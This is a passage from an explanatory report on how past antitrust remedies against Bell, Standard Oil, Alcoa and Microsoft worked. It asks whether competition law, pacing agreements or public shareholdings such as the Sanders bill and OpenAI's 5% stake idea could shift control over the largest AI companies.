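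Other changes in the early 1980s could explain part of the overall increase. Software became easier to patent in 1981, a new federal court for patent appeals opened in 1982, and regulators had just relaxed their rules on data services. Watzinger and Schnitzer still found an increase of 16.1% after leaving out software and data patents. Telecommunications companies unrelated to Bell also raised their research spending from about 4% to 6% of sales, which suggests that they were inventing more, not just filing more patents.

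Some of the power AT&T lost went abroad. The United States went from a trade surplus of $1.1 billion in telecommunications equipment in 1978 to a deficit of $2.6 billion in 1988. The break-up was also partly reversed over the following decades, as the Baby Bells merged with one another. In 2005 one of them, SBC, bought what remained of AT&T and took its name.

### German patents and American aluminium plants

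Licensing worked better in chemicals than in telephony. During the First World War, the US government seized German-owned patents under the Trading with the Enemy Act. It passed thousands of chemical patents to the Chemical Foundation, a new private corporation that licensed them to American firms. Moser and Voena (2012), in *Compulsory Licensing*, examined nearly 130,000 chemical inventions and compared how American patenting changed in fields that the licensing affected to different degrees. They estimate that licensing increased domestic invention by 20%.

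Access to customers probably explains the contrast with Bell. German dye makers could not stop American textile mills from buying American dyes, and the war and later tariffs made German imports scarcer. American firms with a licence therefore had buyers for their dyes, as the electronics companies had for their products after 1956.

German inventors seem to have kept inventing after losing control of their patents. Baten, Bianchi and Moser studied patents and found that licensing was associated with a 28% increase in invention in Germany. Because of war-related demand, the licensed fields were ones that would otherwise have done worse, so the true effect may be larger. This is some evidence against the fear that companies will stop inventing if they lose their exclusive rights, though seizing an enemy's property in wartime is a one-off event that other companies may not expect to face.

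The American government created competitors in the aluminium industry by providing them with factories. The Aluminum Company of America (Alcoa) was the country's only producer of new aluminium for about half a century, until Reynolds Metals opened a smelter in 1941. During the Second World War, the government paid for a large expansion of the industry and had Alcoa build and run most of the new plants. In 1945 a federal appeals court ruled that Alcoa had illegally monopolised the market, but it postponed the remedy until the government had disposed of the plants.

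The Surplus Property Act of 1944 required officials to discourage monopoly when they sold wartime assets. They ended Alcoa's leases on government-owned aluminium plants and sold or leased most of the plants to Reynolds and to a company owned by industrialist Henry Kaiser, often for much less than the plants had cost. Alcoa also agreed to give the new operators free licences for the patents they needed. Within a few years Alcoa had roughly half of the country's smelting capacity, Reynolds about 30% and Kaiser about 20%. In 1950 a judge decided he no longer needed to break up Alcoa.

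This was a clear transfer of power under the four-part test. Reynolds and Kaiser owned or leased their own plants, made their own production decisions and were still operating after the wartime emergency ended. The transfer was also unusually easy for the government, which already owned the assets and only had to take back Alcoa's leases. It could have kept the assets, as it did with public power. No study with a comparison group shows how the sale affected prices or invention. Demand for aluminium was growing quickly, and three large producers can still follow one another's prices.

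### Standard Oil's shareholders

Standard Oil dominated American oil refining in the late nineteenth century, largely through its control of pipelines and favourable contracts with railways. In 1911 the Supreme Court upheld an order to split it into 34 companies. The parent company complied by giving its shareholders stock in each former subsidiary, in proportion to their holdings. John D. Rockefeller, who had owned about a quarter of Standard Oil, now owned about a quarter of each piece. The shares rose sharply in the following months, making him considerably richer.

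The companies created by the 1911 breakup of Standard Oil had little reason to compete while the same people owned them. Most had served a particular region or stage of production before the breakup, and they largely kept to it. In a 1917 report on petrol prices, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US competition authority, found that the Standard companies still divided the country into territories and linked this to their common shareholders. In 1950, the judge in the Alcoa case avoided a similar problem by ordering the main shareholders who held stock in both Alcoa and its Canadian sister company to sell their stock in one or the other.

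But the break-up did give each company its own board, and the Indiana company's board used its independence almost at once. Daniel Yergin describes the case in *The Prize* (1990), a history of the oil industry. William Burton, a chemist at the company when it was still a Standard subsidiary, had found a way to get more petrol from each barrel of crude oil by heating it under pressure. He asked Standard's headquarters in New York for about $1 million to build the equipment, but the directors refused, partly because they feared an explosion. After the break-up, Indiana's directors went ahead. The process was in commercial use by 1913, and other companies paid to license it.

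Watzinger and Schnitzer found a wider increase in invention. They estimate that patenting in oil-related fields rose 14.9% relative to other fields in the same technology classes (95% confidence interval 5.3% to 24.6%). The increase began in 1913, after almost two decades of similar trends in both sets of fields.

This estimate is weaker than the one for Bell. Patent records before 1910 rarely name the company that owned the invention, so the researchers could not identify the fields in which Standard Oil had worked. Instead, they treated a field as oil-related if at least one of its patents from 1931 to 1940 had the word "oil" in the title or the owner's name. This method may have selected fields that grew for other reasons, such as the spread of the car. The result is consistent with a useful break-up, but it can't show how much more competition there would have been if the successor companies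 had also had different owners.

### The Microsoft case

The Microsoft case went from a break-up order to a conduct settlement in little more than two years. The Justice Department and a group of states had sued the company in 1998 for illegally protecting its Windows monopoly. They were most concerned about its treatment of Netscape, whose web browser might have become a platform for software that did not need Windows. In June 2000 Judge Thomas Penfield Jackson ordered Microsoft to split into two companies, one with Windows and the other with Office, the browser and the rest of the software.

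In June 2001 the appeals court unanimously upheld the finding that Microsoft had illegally maintained its monopoly, but threw out the order to break up the company. Judge Jackson had not held a hearing on the remedy or adequately explained his choice, and he had talked privately to reporters about the case. The Justice Department, by then under a new administration, announced in September that it would no longer seek a break-up, and settled with Microsoft two months later. A different judge approved most of the settlement in November 2002.

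The settlement stopped Microsoft from punishing PC makers that promoted rival software. It also required the company to publish technical information that other programs needed to work with Windows and to license the protocols that Windows computers used to communicate with servers. A committee of three technical experts monitored compliance. Microsoft took years to document the protocols adequately, and the court extended this part of the settlement, which ended in 2011.

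People still disagree about whether the settlement helped later entrants. The legal scholar Tim Wu, among others, argues that the case made Microsoft cautious and so left room for companies such as Google. Most people reached Google's search engine through Microsoft's browser, and Microsoft could have steered them to its own search engine instead. Bill Gates gave this view some support in 2019, when he said that the case had distracted him and that people would otherwise be using Windows Mobile, but he had an interest in blaming the government for Microsoft's failure in smartphones.

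Sceptics point out that Microsoft remained dominant in the markets the case was about. Internet Explorer's share of browser use was still above 90% in the years just after the settlement, and Windows remained by far the most common operating system on personal computers for at least another decade. Google and Apple overtook Microsoft in search and smartphones, where Windows gave it less of an advantage. Similarly, after the 1956 Bell decree, invention increased only outside Bell's main market.

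The evidence for Microsoft is much weaker than for Bell because researchers can't compare Microsoft with a similar company that wasn't sued. Even if Microsoft did hold back, the cause may have been years of litigation or the European Commission's separate case against it. A separate Office company might have released its software for rival operating systems, which would have tested Jackson's remedy directly, but the remedy was reversed on appeal.

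### Merger remedies and the problem of selection

Merger cases are far more common than monopoly cases, so authorities can compare many remedies at once. A competition authority may let two companies merge on condition that they sell part of the combined business. This sale, called a divestiture, is usually meant to preserve existing competition, whereas a break-up is meant to create competition that a monopolist has prevented.

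The FTC (2017) examined 89 of its own merger orders from 2006 to 2012 and concluded that its remedies had protected or restored competition in the vast majority of cases. It found that every buyer of an ongoing business succeeded, but some buyers of selected assets did not. A company that buys a working business also gets its staff, customers and suppliers, while one that buys a brand or a factory may have to find these itself. Where buyers could raise concerns about the process, 78% of orders were likely to succeed if they reported none, compared with 56% if they reported some, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter Kaye Scholer.

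The FTC was judging its own work, and critics read the same numbers less favourably. Hughes Hubbard's *FTC Issues Report Confirming the Effectiveness of Its Own Merger Remedies* points out that about 20% of the orders the FTC studied in depth failed to maintain or restore competition. The study period also excluded two later failures, in which buyers of assets from the Hertz-Dollar Thrifty and Albertsons-Safeway mergers went bankrupt within a year.

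The study provides little evidence on whether structural remedies work better than conduct remedies, because almost all of the 89 orders involved some divestiture, as Economists Incorporated's *FTC Again Looks at Merger Remedies* observes. The economist John Kwoka tried to make that comparison in *Mergers, Merger Control, and Remedies* (2015), which combines published studies of price changes after individual mergers. Prices rose on average even where authorities had imposed remedies, and rose more after conduct remedies than after divestitures. Kwoka argues that this is because a conduct remedy requires a company to act against its own interests, while a divestiture gives the assets to somebody with different interests. But very few of his cases involved conduct remedies, and two FTC economists, Michael Vita and David Osinski, criticised his sample and statistical methods.

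Even a much larger sample would still have a selection problem, because authorities choose remedies to fit cases. Suppose either kind of remedy would succeed in 90% of easy cases and 50% of hard ones. If an authority orders divestitures in all the easy cases and conduct remedies in all the hard ones, divestitures will succeed 90% of the time and conduct remedies only 50%, even though the two are equally effective in cases of equal difficulty. The FTC's results may have the same problem, since a merger may be easier to fix when the companies have a complete business to sell.

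The 1956 Bell study partly answers this. The government wanted to free Bell's telephone patents because Bell had used them against competitors, but 58% of the patents in the decree were used mainly in other industries and were covered only because Bell owned them. Officials had not picked them for their promise, so the increase in citations is better evidence of cause and effect than a success rate. It is still evidence only about licensing. The government chose licensing over a break-up in 1956 for political and military reasons. By 1984 many more companies were ready to enter telecommunications, which might explain some of the difference between the two outcomes.

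### Patents, prices and the direction of technology

Researchers measured the effects of these interventions mainly by patents, market entry and prices. None of these directly measures who set the direction of a technology. A small firm's patent may give it little influence if a large company decides whether anyone will use the invention, and prices can fall without anyone new gaining a say in what companies develop.

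Watzinger and Schnitzer came closest to measuring the direction of innovation. They counted how many of the patent office's narrowest technology categories contained at least one new patent each year. Computer networks arranged in a loop and those arranged in a star are separate categories, for example, so a higher count suggests that inventors are trying more approaches. After the 1984 break-up, the count rose by 7.0% in telecommunications relative to other fields, and by 8.9% when Bell's own patents were excluded. New patents also cited Bell's 25% less often. The vocabulary of new patents differed slightly from that of earlier ones, but this change could have been due to chance.

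These results suggest that one company had less influence over what everyone else invented. They do not show who decided which inventions reached the public. In one such decision, AT&T's managers kept secret an answering machine that Clarence Hickman built at Bell Laboratories in 1934, because they expected customers to make fewer calls if they thought somebody might record them. AT&T never patented the machine, so a patent count would not reflect that decision.

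## Could competition law loosen the hold of the largest AI companies?

Competition law could probably loosen the largest AI companies' hold over their customers and smaller rivals, though it would do much less to change who decides what those companies train. Ordinary antitrust cases are also slow. The Microsoft case took about three and a half years to reach a settlement, which did not break up the company, and an AI model can be out of date within months. The American law professors Narechania and Sitaraman (2024), in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, therefore want regulators to set rules before any abuse happens, drawing on the law of railways, telephones and other utilities. They argue that regulators need not wait for the technology to settle, because the same few companies still control chips and cloud computing even as models change quickly.

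### Rules from railways and telephones

Structural separation bars a firm in one layer of a supply chain from owning a business in another. Narechania and Sitaraman want above all to separate cloud computing from the layers that depend on it, so that a company renting out data centres could not also train models or sell AI applications. Amazon, Microsoft and Google would each have to split. Anthropic rents computing power from Google while competing with Google's Gemini, and after a split its supplier would have no model of its own to favour. If regulators decided that chips and cloud work better together, Google could keep designing processors for its data centres.

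Separation is attractive mainly because it is easy to enforce. A regulator only has to know what a company owns, not whether it treated somebody unfairly. Narechania and Sitaraman cite the Hepburn Act of 1906, which stopped American railways from carrying most goods in which they had an interest. Otherwise a railway that owned a coal mine could have denied wagons to other mines. But in 1909 the Supreme Court held that a railway could still carry coal from a company in which it only owned shares, which gave railways an easy way round the rule. A similar gap in an AI law would let Amazon and Google keep their interest in models through their stakes in Anthropic.

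Separation could also leave the same shareholders in control, as the Standard Oil break-up did. Few buyers could afford Google's cloud business, so Alphabet would probably give its shareholders stock in a new company instead. If that company copied Alphabet's voting structure, Larry Page and Sergey Brin would hold most of the votes in both.

A non-discrimination duty lets a company own businesses in several layers but requires it to treat outsiders as it treats its own divisions. It must serve nearly everyone who asks, at the same published prices. Narechania and Sitaraman would consider this duty for cloud providers, model developers and, while chips are scarce, chip companies. Small application makers would gain most, because a model developer could not refuse them or charge them more than their larger competitors. They consider the duty second best on its own. Regulators have to investigate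 individual prices and decisions, and customers may be afraid to report a supplier they depend on. But the duty also bars a cloud company with no models of its own from favouring one customer over another, which separation does not.

Equal treatment is hard to define when chips are scarce. Suppose a chip designer has 1 million chips and two customers, one ordering 1.5 million and the other 500,000. Filling half of each order would give the larger customer 750,000 chips and the smaller one 250,000, which preserves the three-to-one ratio between them and rewards customers for ordering more than they need. If each received 500,000 instead, the smaller customer would get its full order and the larger one only a third. Whoever chose between these rules would have a good deal of power over AI development.

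Interoperability rules make it easier to leave a supplier. Telephone companies, for example, had to let customers keep their numbers when they switched. Narechania and Sitaraman suggest rules that would make it easier to move between clouds, and a common API that would let an application built on an OpenAI model send its requests to a Google model instead. Application makers would gain bargaining power, and new model developers could win customers more easily. The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, requires cloud providers to help customers switch and bans switching charges from January 2027. For simple requests, a common API may add little, since services such as OpenRouter already offer many models through one interface.

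They also suggest that regulators could require federated learning, in which several companies train one shared model while each keeps its own data. A company with few users would benefit from a model trained on data from all the companies' users. This might reduce the advantage of having the most customers, but it doesn't settle who would decide what the shared model is for.

The two professors do not include compulsory licensing among their tools, although it greatly helped newcomers after the Bell decree of 1956. Free patent licences would probably help less in AI, because developers protect their models mainly by keeping the weights, data and training methods secret. The closest the professors come is suggesting that companies might have to share their techniques for filtering personal information and removing duplicates from training data.

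The advocacy group Open Markets Institute wants to go further. Its *Competition policy, rigorously applied to AI, will ensure AI benefits the public* calls for taking cloud computing away from the largest platforms and regulating it as a public utility. It would treat the data that platforms collect while providing essential services as public, and set public-interest rules for access to it. It would also reverse existing investments and partnerships as well as block new ones.

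AI Now Institute's *Promote a Sharp-Edged Competition Toolkit to De-Rig the AI Market* suggests several ways to separate AI businesses. One would keep cloud companies out of the market for models, another would stop chip designers from investing in AI developers, and a third would keep model developers out of other AI markets. The second would have stopped Nvidia and AMD from buying shares in Anthropic. The third is drastic because OpenAI might have to give up either ChatGPT or the models behind it. The institute also wants closer scrutiny of mergers, which would presumably have covered Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face. Neither group's list covers the cost of separation.

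### OpenAI and Cursor

A dispute between OpenAI and SpaceX in 2026 shows what these rules might change. Cursor, a code editor that lets users choose between AI models from several developers, had bought access to OpenAI's models for nearly four years. In April, SpaceX obtained an option to buy Cursor's parent company for $60 billion, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Ends Cursor Partnership Over SpaceX Buyout*. The purchase closed on 14 August. SpaceX already owned xAI, so one of OpenAI's customers now belonged to a competitor.

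Two weeks later OpenAI gave notice that it would end the contract, and proposed a cut-off date of 12 November. The contract allowed OpenAI to cancel within a limited time after a change of control. In *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*, OpenAI said it could not be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms. Twitter had broken its contract with OpenAI after Elon Musk bought Twitter, and Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms of service. According to Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition*, xAI had trained its models on the output of OpenAI's models, a practice known as distillation. OpenAI also cited its responsibility for how customers would use Astra, its next model, and refused to supply Cursor with any future models.

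The immediate damage would have been small. Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, put OpenAI's share of the editor's traffic at about 5%, but said his company had trusted OpenAI's platform to be "neutral infrastructure" (International Business Times, *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models*). Programmers could still have connected their own OpenAI accounts for chat and agent requests, but not for autocomplete or background agents (Tom's Guide, *OpenAI is leaving Cursor in November*). Anthropic promised more computing power for Claude in Cursor.

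OpenAI never cut off access. On 12 November it extended the arrangement without setting a new date, according to Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face*. On 2 December it announced a new agreement with SpaceX, which had just renamed the editor Grok Build. *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX's Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the editor now offers the whole GPT-6 family, including Astra, and that the agreement strengthens protections around the use of OpenAI's models and their output. Neither company disclosed the financial terms, according to The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models*.

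Clubic relays guesses from TechCrunch about why OpenAI changed its mind. OpenAI may have wanted more revenue before listing its shares, and SpaceX may hope to rent data centres to OpenAI. If so, SpaceX could offer OpenAI things that an independent start-up could not.

| Rule | Could SpaceX have bought Cursor? | Could OpenAI have ended Cursor's access? |
|---|---|---|
| The contract as it stood | Yes | Yes, within a limited time after the sale |
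| Non-discrimination duty on model developers | Yes | Only for a reason it applied to all customers |
| Cloud separated from models and applications | Only if it stopped renting out data centres | Yes |
| Models separated from applications | Only if it gave up xAI's models | Yes, but with no coding tool of its own to favour |

Under a non-discrimination duty, OpenAI would have had to offer Cursor the same models as other coding tools, including Astra, and could not have refused just because Cursor had changed owners. It could still have banned distillation, as long as the ban applied to everyone. A regulator or court would then have decided whether the past conduct of Musk's other companies justified refusing Cursor.

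Security concerns make a duty to supply AI models difficult to write. Without an exception for dangerous capabilities, the law could force a developer to supply a powerful model to a customer it had good reason to distrust. But a developer could use a broad exception to refuse any competitor.

The effect of separation would have depended on which businesses the law separated. SpaceX rents computing power to Anthropic, so the cloud rule might have forced it to choose between that business and owning both xAI and Cursor. But the rule would not have stopped OpenAI from turning customers away. Separating models from applications would have prevented the conflict of interest, but it would have meant reorganising almost the whole industry, including OpenAI's own coding business. None of these rules would have given Cursor or its users a say in what OpenAI trains.

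### What competition authorities have done

Competition authorities have mostly studied AI partnerships without changing them. In January 2024 the FTC ordered the five companies involved to provide information about Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Alphabet's partnerships with Anthropic. Its staff reported a year later that the cloud companies had received shares of equity or revenue and, in some cases, rights to be consulted or to exercise some control. The developers had also committed to spending much of the money invested in them on their partners' cloud services. The staff warned that such deals could make it harder for other developers to get computing power and engineers, and could give cloud companies sensitive information about their partners, but the report imposed no obligations.

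Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) considered whether several AI partnerships counted as mergers. In March 2025 it decided that Microsoft had had material influence over OpenAI since 2019 but had not since acquired control, so it could not investigate the partnership under the merger rules. It had already concluded that Google lacked material influence over Anthropic and that Amazon's deal with Anthropic fell below the legal thresholds. The CMA treated Microsoft's hiring of most of the staff of Inflection, a smaller developer, as a merger, but cleared it. The European Commission also concluded in 2024 that Microsoft had not acquired lasting control of OpenAI.

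Merger law fits partnerships between cloud companies and AI developers badly because it applies to changes of control. A cloud company can influence a developer through computing contracts and a minority stake without controlling it. OpenAI became less dependent on Microsoft through negotiation instead. Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's computing in January 2025 and its right of first refusal that October. Attention from regulators may have helped, but no authority ordered either change.

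The American case against Google's search business led to a remedy. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta found that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly, partly by paying other companies to make its search engine the default on browsers and phones. The Justice Department wanted Google to sell its Chrome browser. It also wanted Google to sell its stakes in AI companies, including Anthropic, but dropped that demand in March 2025.

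In September 2025 Mehta refused to order Google to sell Chrome. He instead banned exclusive contracts for distributing Google's search engine, Chrome and the Gemini app, and ordered Google to share some of its search index and user data with qualified competitors. Chatbot developers can qualify, and better search data would help their chatbots answer questions about recent events. Google can still pay for default placement, and the remedies last only six years. Google appealed in January 2026, and the government also appealed soon afterwards.

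| Action | Outcome | Type of remedy |
|---|---|---|
| FTC study of partnerships, 2024–25 | A staff report | None |
| CMA partnership reviews, 2023–25 | All deals went ahead unchanged | None |
| European Commission's review of Microsoft and OpenAI, 2024 | No lasting control, so no merger case | None |
| Google search case, 2025 | Shared data and no exclusive contracts, with both sides appealing | Conduct |

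Like the 1956 Bell decree, the data-sharing order gives competitors a resource the dominant company built. But Google keeps its chips, its cloud business, its laboratory and its stake in Anthropic.

### Economies of scale

Economies of scale could undo a break-up of AI developers. Suppose training a frontier model costs $5 billion. A company with 500 million users spends $10 per user on training. If a court split that company into five, each with 100 million users and its own model to train, each would spend $50 per user. Whichever grew fastest could charge less than the others and might eventually buy them, much as the Baby Bells merged after 1984.

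Narechania and Sitaraman largely avoid this problem because they would not divide any layer into smaller pieces. Narechania has argued that machine learning has some characteristics of a natural monopoly, a market that one company can serve more cheaply than several could. A separated cloud company could remain as large as before, just as railways stayed large after losing the right to carry their own coal. But the cloud market would remain concentrated, so customers would still need a regulator to protect them from high prices.

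Separation also raises a harder problem, because cloud companies such as Amazon pay for much of AI development. If the law forbade these investments, Anthropic could probably raise the money from stock-market investors, now that its shares are listed. A new laboratory could not do so as easily, and a rule meant to spread power might leave it without its most likely backers. The law could still allow cloud companies to lend money instead of buying shares, but a large creditor can also have a lot of influence.

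### Competition with China

Mark Zuckerberg has argued that breaking up American technology companies would let Chinese ones dominate. Sitaraman and Pascal, in *The National Security Case for Public AI*, reply that this assumes both that monopolies innovate better than regulated, competitive markets and that American companies act in the national interest. Defenders of large companies often cite AT&T's Bell Laboratories, but AT&T was a regulated monopoly with public-service obligations. Sitaraman and Pascal also point out that most big technology companies do business in China, depend on it for hardware or have tried to enter its market. They add that a government that relies on a few companies is exposed to the whims of their owners, and cite Musk's control of the Starlink satellite network during the war in Ukraine as an example.

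Sitaraman, in *Antimonopoly and Artificial Intelligence*, also uses the success of the Chinese developer DeepSeek to argue against national champions. In his account, this small company surprised the American giants by matching or exceeding their performance with a fraction of their resources. This is some evidence that size and money don't guarantee a lead. But cost comparisons are uncertain, and one company's success is weak evidence of how a break-up would affect the others.

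These are good reasons not to equate the interests of Google or OpenAI with those of the United States, but they do not show that a separation would be harmless during a close race. Splitting Google's cloud business from its laboratory could occupy managers and engineers for years, and nobody has a good estimate of how much this would reduce the American lead. The Bell break-up was followed by more American invention but also by a trade deficit in telephone equipment. Non-discrimination and interoperability rules pose less risk to the American lead because they leave companies intact.

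### Antitrust law and agreements to slow down

Antitrust law is meant to make companies compete, but some AI developers now want to agree to slow down. On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to pace frontier development until safety research could catch up. He wrote that the government would need to issue a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations, according to The Indian Express's *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) describes a wider request to Congress and federal regulators to exempt a coordinated slowdown.

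The legal risk comes from the Sherman Act's ban on agreements that restrain trade. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that a court could regard a pacing agreement as a deal between competitors to restrict output or slow innovation. An existing law on cooperative research offers only partial protection, because it mainly helps companies that do research together and is poorly suited to an agreement to do less research. Within days, ABC15's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reported a suit claiming that the four companies had coordinated to slow AI development, potentially harming paying subscribers.

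Competition officials were mostly unsympathetic to the request for an antitrust exemption. Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the FTC, said that "regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that the companies wanted protection from newcomers. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* also quotes Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division under President Biden, as saying that legitimate cooperation on safety needs no exemption. Stanley Woodward, who now heads the division, offered to meet any laboratory with a concrete concern. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse. Even Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief lobbyist, thought his company did not need a waiver to discuss safety with Anthropic and Google.

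The officials are probably right about sharing safety information. A joint policy statement from 2014 already assures companies that they can exchange technical details of cyber threats, as long as they leave out prices, output and business plans. A laboratory could reasonably expect the same treatment if it warned competitors about a new jailbreak.

According to Mondaq, the 2014 statement does not settle whether laboratories may agree on when to release models or how large a training run may be. An older Supreme Court decision suggests that safety may be a weak defence for such agreements. In 1978 the Court rejected a professional society of engineers' argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from cheap and dangerous work, because antitrust law does not let competitors decide for themselves that competition is harmful. The Justice Department could still tell laboratories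 in advance that it did not intend to sue over a particular agreement, but that would not stop subscribers from suing.

Amodei's worry therefore has some basis, at least for agreements on pace. But an exemption would let the largest developers decide together how fast AI should advance. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the Canadian developer Cohere, objected that "a small group of commercially aligned companies" should not write the rules behind an antitrust waiver. Congress could avoid the conflict by setting limits itself or authorising an agency to set them. Companies would then be following the law instead of agreeing with their competitors, and a public body would decide when the limits ended.

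## Would public shareholdings give the public control?

A public shareholding would give the public control over an AI company only if the shares carried enough votes and the people casting them answered to the public. Most of the stakes companies and officials discussed in 2026 would give the public money but little or no say. The main exception is a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders that would give a public fund half the votes in nearly every large American AI company.

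### Half the shares without half the votes

A shareholder can control a company without owning most of it. Mark Zuckerberg holds most of Meta's votes with less than a fifth of its shares, because most of his shares carry ten votes each. Suppose a company's founder holds 10 shares with ten votes each, and other investors hold 90 shares with one vote each. The founder has 100 of the 190 votes, so the other investors together cannot outvote her.

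The company then issues 100 one-vote shares to a public fund. The fund owns 50% of the company but has only 100 of 290 votes, or about 34%. The founder also has 100 votes, so the other investors' votes now decide any dispute between her and the fund. They may well side with her if the fund wants to delay a profitable product. If her shares carried twenty votes each, she would have 200 of 390 votes and would still control the company with 5% of its shares.

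Even a majority of the votes gives shareholders only indirect influence over AI development. In an American company, shareholders elect the directors and approve major steps such as mergers. The directors appoint the chief executive, who decides with other managers what to train. A public fund that wanted to stop a training run would therefore need support from directors. Those directors might face lawsuits if they put safety before profit, because directors normally owe their duties to the company and its shareholders.

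### The Sanders bill

Sanders introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* in the U.S. Senate on 18 June 2026. It would impose a 50% tax, payable in stock, on companies with more than $200 million a year in revenue from AI. The bill covers AI data centres, the chips inside them and advanced robotics as well as model developers, so Nvidia would have to pay. Developers are covered if their models took at least 10²⁵ computing operations to train.

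The companies would have to issue new shares. As American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?* explains, a company with 100 shares could not hand over 50 of them, but would have to create another 100. The new shares would also have to match the existing ones "by class of interest". In the example above, the company would issue 10 shares with ten votes each and 90 with one vote each, giving the fund 190 of 380 votes. If all 100 new shares had one vote each, the fund would hold 100 of 290.

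| | Founder | Other investors | Public fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the new shares | 100 votes (53%) | 90 votes (47%) | None |
| 100 one-vote shares for the fund | 100 votes (34%) | 90 votes (31%) | 100 votes (34%) |
| Matching shares, as in the Sanders bill | 100 votes (26%) | 90 votes (24%) | 190 votes (50%) |

With exactly half the votes, the fund could block any decision that needs a majority, but it could not win a vote if all the other shareholders voted against it. In practice many small shareholders never vote, so the fund would usually win. The rule is harder to apply to Anthropic, whose founders get their voting majority from a single special share. Issuing a second special share might split those votes in two, but the bill does not specify this.

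The levy would apply again whenever a company issued more shares, including shares for staff, although Sanders calls it a one-time tax. Suppose the company in the example, now with 200 shares, sells 20 more to an investor. It would have to give another 20 to the fund, so the investor would get 20 of 240 shares (8.3%) instead of 20 of 220 (9.1%). This keeps the public stake at 50%, but makes it more expensive for a developer to raise money. A company that underpaid would owe enough extra shares to bring the fund's stake to 60%.

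A new Independent Commission for Democratic AI would cast the fund's votes and name as many directors as those votes allowed. The president would appoint its seven members, with the Senate's consent, from lists drawn up by the Senate majority leader and the Speaker of the House. Members would serve five-year terms and could not have worked for an AI company in the previous two years. The commission would have to publish its votes every quarter.

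The commission would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. Its directors could put these goals ahead of profit, and shareholders could not sue them for doing so. This would solve the problem of directors' duties, but the bill does not rank the five goals. A director who thought a model was unsafe might have to weigh safety against solvency if the company needed the revenue.

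In his office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, Sanders argues that Americans must be able to slow AI down, but another clause in his bill could defeat that aim. It bars the commission from using its votes to coordinate how rival companies compete, or in a way that has that effect, so voting for a slower training schedule at both OpenAI and Anthropic might well be illegal. The commission could press each company separately, but the first to agree would risk falling behind.

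The bill would also require companies to separate their AI businesses from everything else within 90 days. Google could hardly divide its data centres, laboratory and search engine in that time. The bill would forbid an AI company from being "held by" an entity in any other business, but it doesn't define the phrase, so it might even force Amazon to sell its minority stake in Anthropic.

Sanders estimates that the fund would start with about $7 trillion. If Congress approved, it could pay out 5% of its value each year, or $350 billion, which is a little over $1,000 for each of roughly 340 million people. But the fund would get cash from its shares only if the companies paid dividends or it sold some of the shares. According to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026), Sanders expected the money to come from dividends and acknowledged that many AI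 firms were not profitable. If dividends came to 0.5% of the companies' value, for example, the fund would receive $35 billion, or about $100 a person. Roll Call also reported that the fund could not sell its shares, but the bill provides only that payouts shall not require a sale.

The bill had not become law by December 2026. Democrats won control of Congress in the November elections, but unfinished bills lapse when a new Congress meets in January, so Sanders would have to introduce it again. The Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) warns that companies or their shareholders might challenge such a law as unconstitutional. The government must pay compensation when it takes private property, so a court might have to decide whether a demand for half a company's stock can count as a tax.

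### The OpenAI and White House proposals

OpenAI proposed a "public wealth fund" in April 2026 to give every citizen a share in the growth that AI produces. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, later discussed giving the government 5% of the company, according to a Financial Times report described in The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly offers the Trump administration a five percent stake*. Under this proposal, other leading American developers would contribute 5% each to a shared fund modelled on Alaska's. Eastern Eye's *Why OpenAI wants the US government to own a £31.9 billion stake* names Anthropic, Google and Meta, but it was unclear whether any of them supported the idea.

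A 5% stake would be worth a lot of money but carry very little power. OpenAI raised money in November at a valuation of about $1.25 trillion, according to Arab48's *بمشاركة "سوفت بنك" و"إم جي إكس"* (2026), so 5% would be worth $62.5 billion, or about $180 per American. A 5% annual payout would give each American about $9 a year. Chivers (2026) notes in *OpenAI considers giving US government 5% stake* that Altman's idea leaves out the board positions that Sanders wants. At Anthropic, 5% of the ordinary shares would carry only about 2.5% of the general vote because of the founders' special share.

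Altman says he wants Americans to share in the gains from AI. *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI*, a discussion published by the Council on Foreign Relations, raised other possible motives, such as winning President Trump's friendship or government contracts. The Decoder adds that a government with a stake would have more reason to rescue OpenAI if the company ran out of money. The Sanders bill forbids the fund from bailing out AI companies, but Congress could still bail them out with other money.

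Trump has talked about public stakes without publishing a plan. In February 2025 he signed an executive order calling for a sovereign wealth fund (a state-owned investment fund). In June 2026 he told reporters that "pieces could be given to the American public", which would become a partner in the industry. The Congressional Research Service had found no published details by July. In late November, Mint's *'Maybe I should do it'* still described OpenAI's 5% stake as something Altman had discussed.

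By then Trump was considering a federal stake in Nvidia. White House officials told the news site Semafor that people should take the idea seriously, but Trump had not yet raised it with the company. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent argued against it, saying Nvidia does not need government aid, according to Townhall's *Trump Pushes Federal Stake in Nvidia As Cabinet Official Warns Against It* (2026).

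| | Sanders bill | OpenAI's idea | Trump's ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 50% of each large AI company | 5% of each leading developer | Unspecified |
| Companies' choice? | Compulsory | Voluntary for OpenAI, unclear for others | Voluntary, from Trump's remarks |
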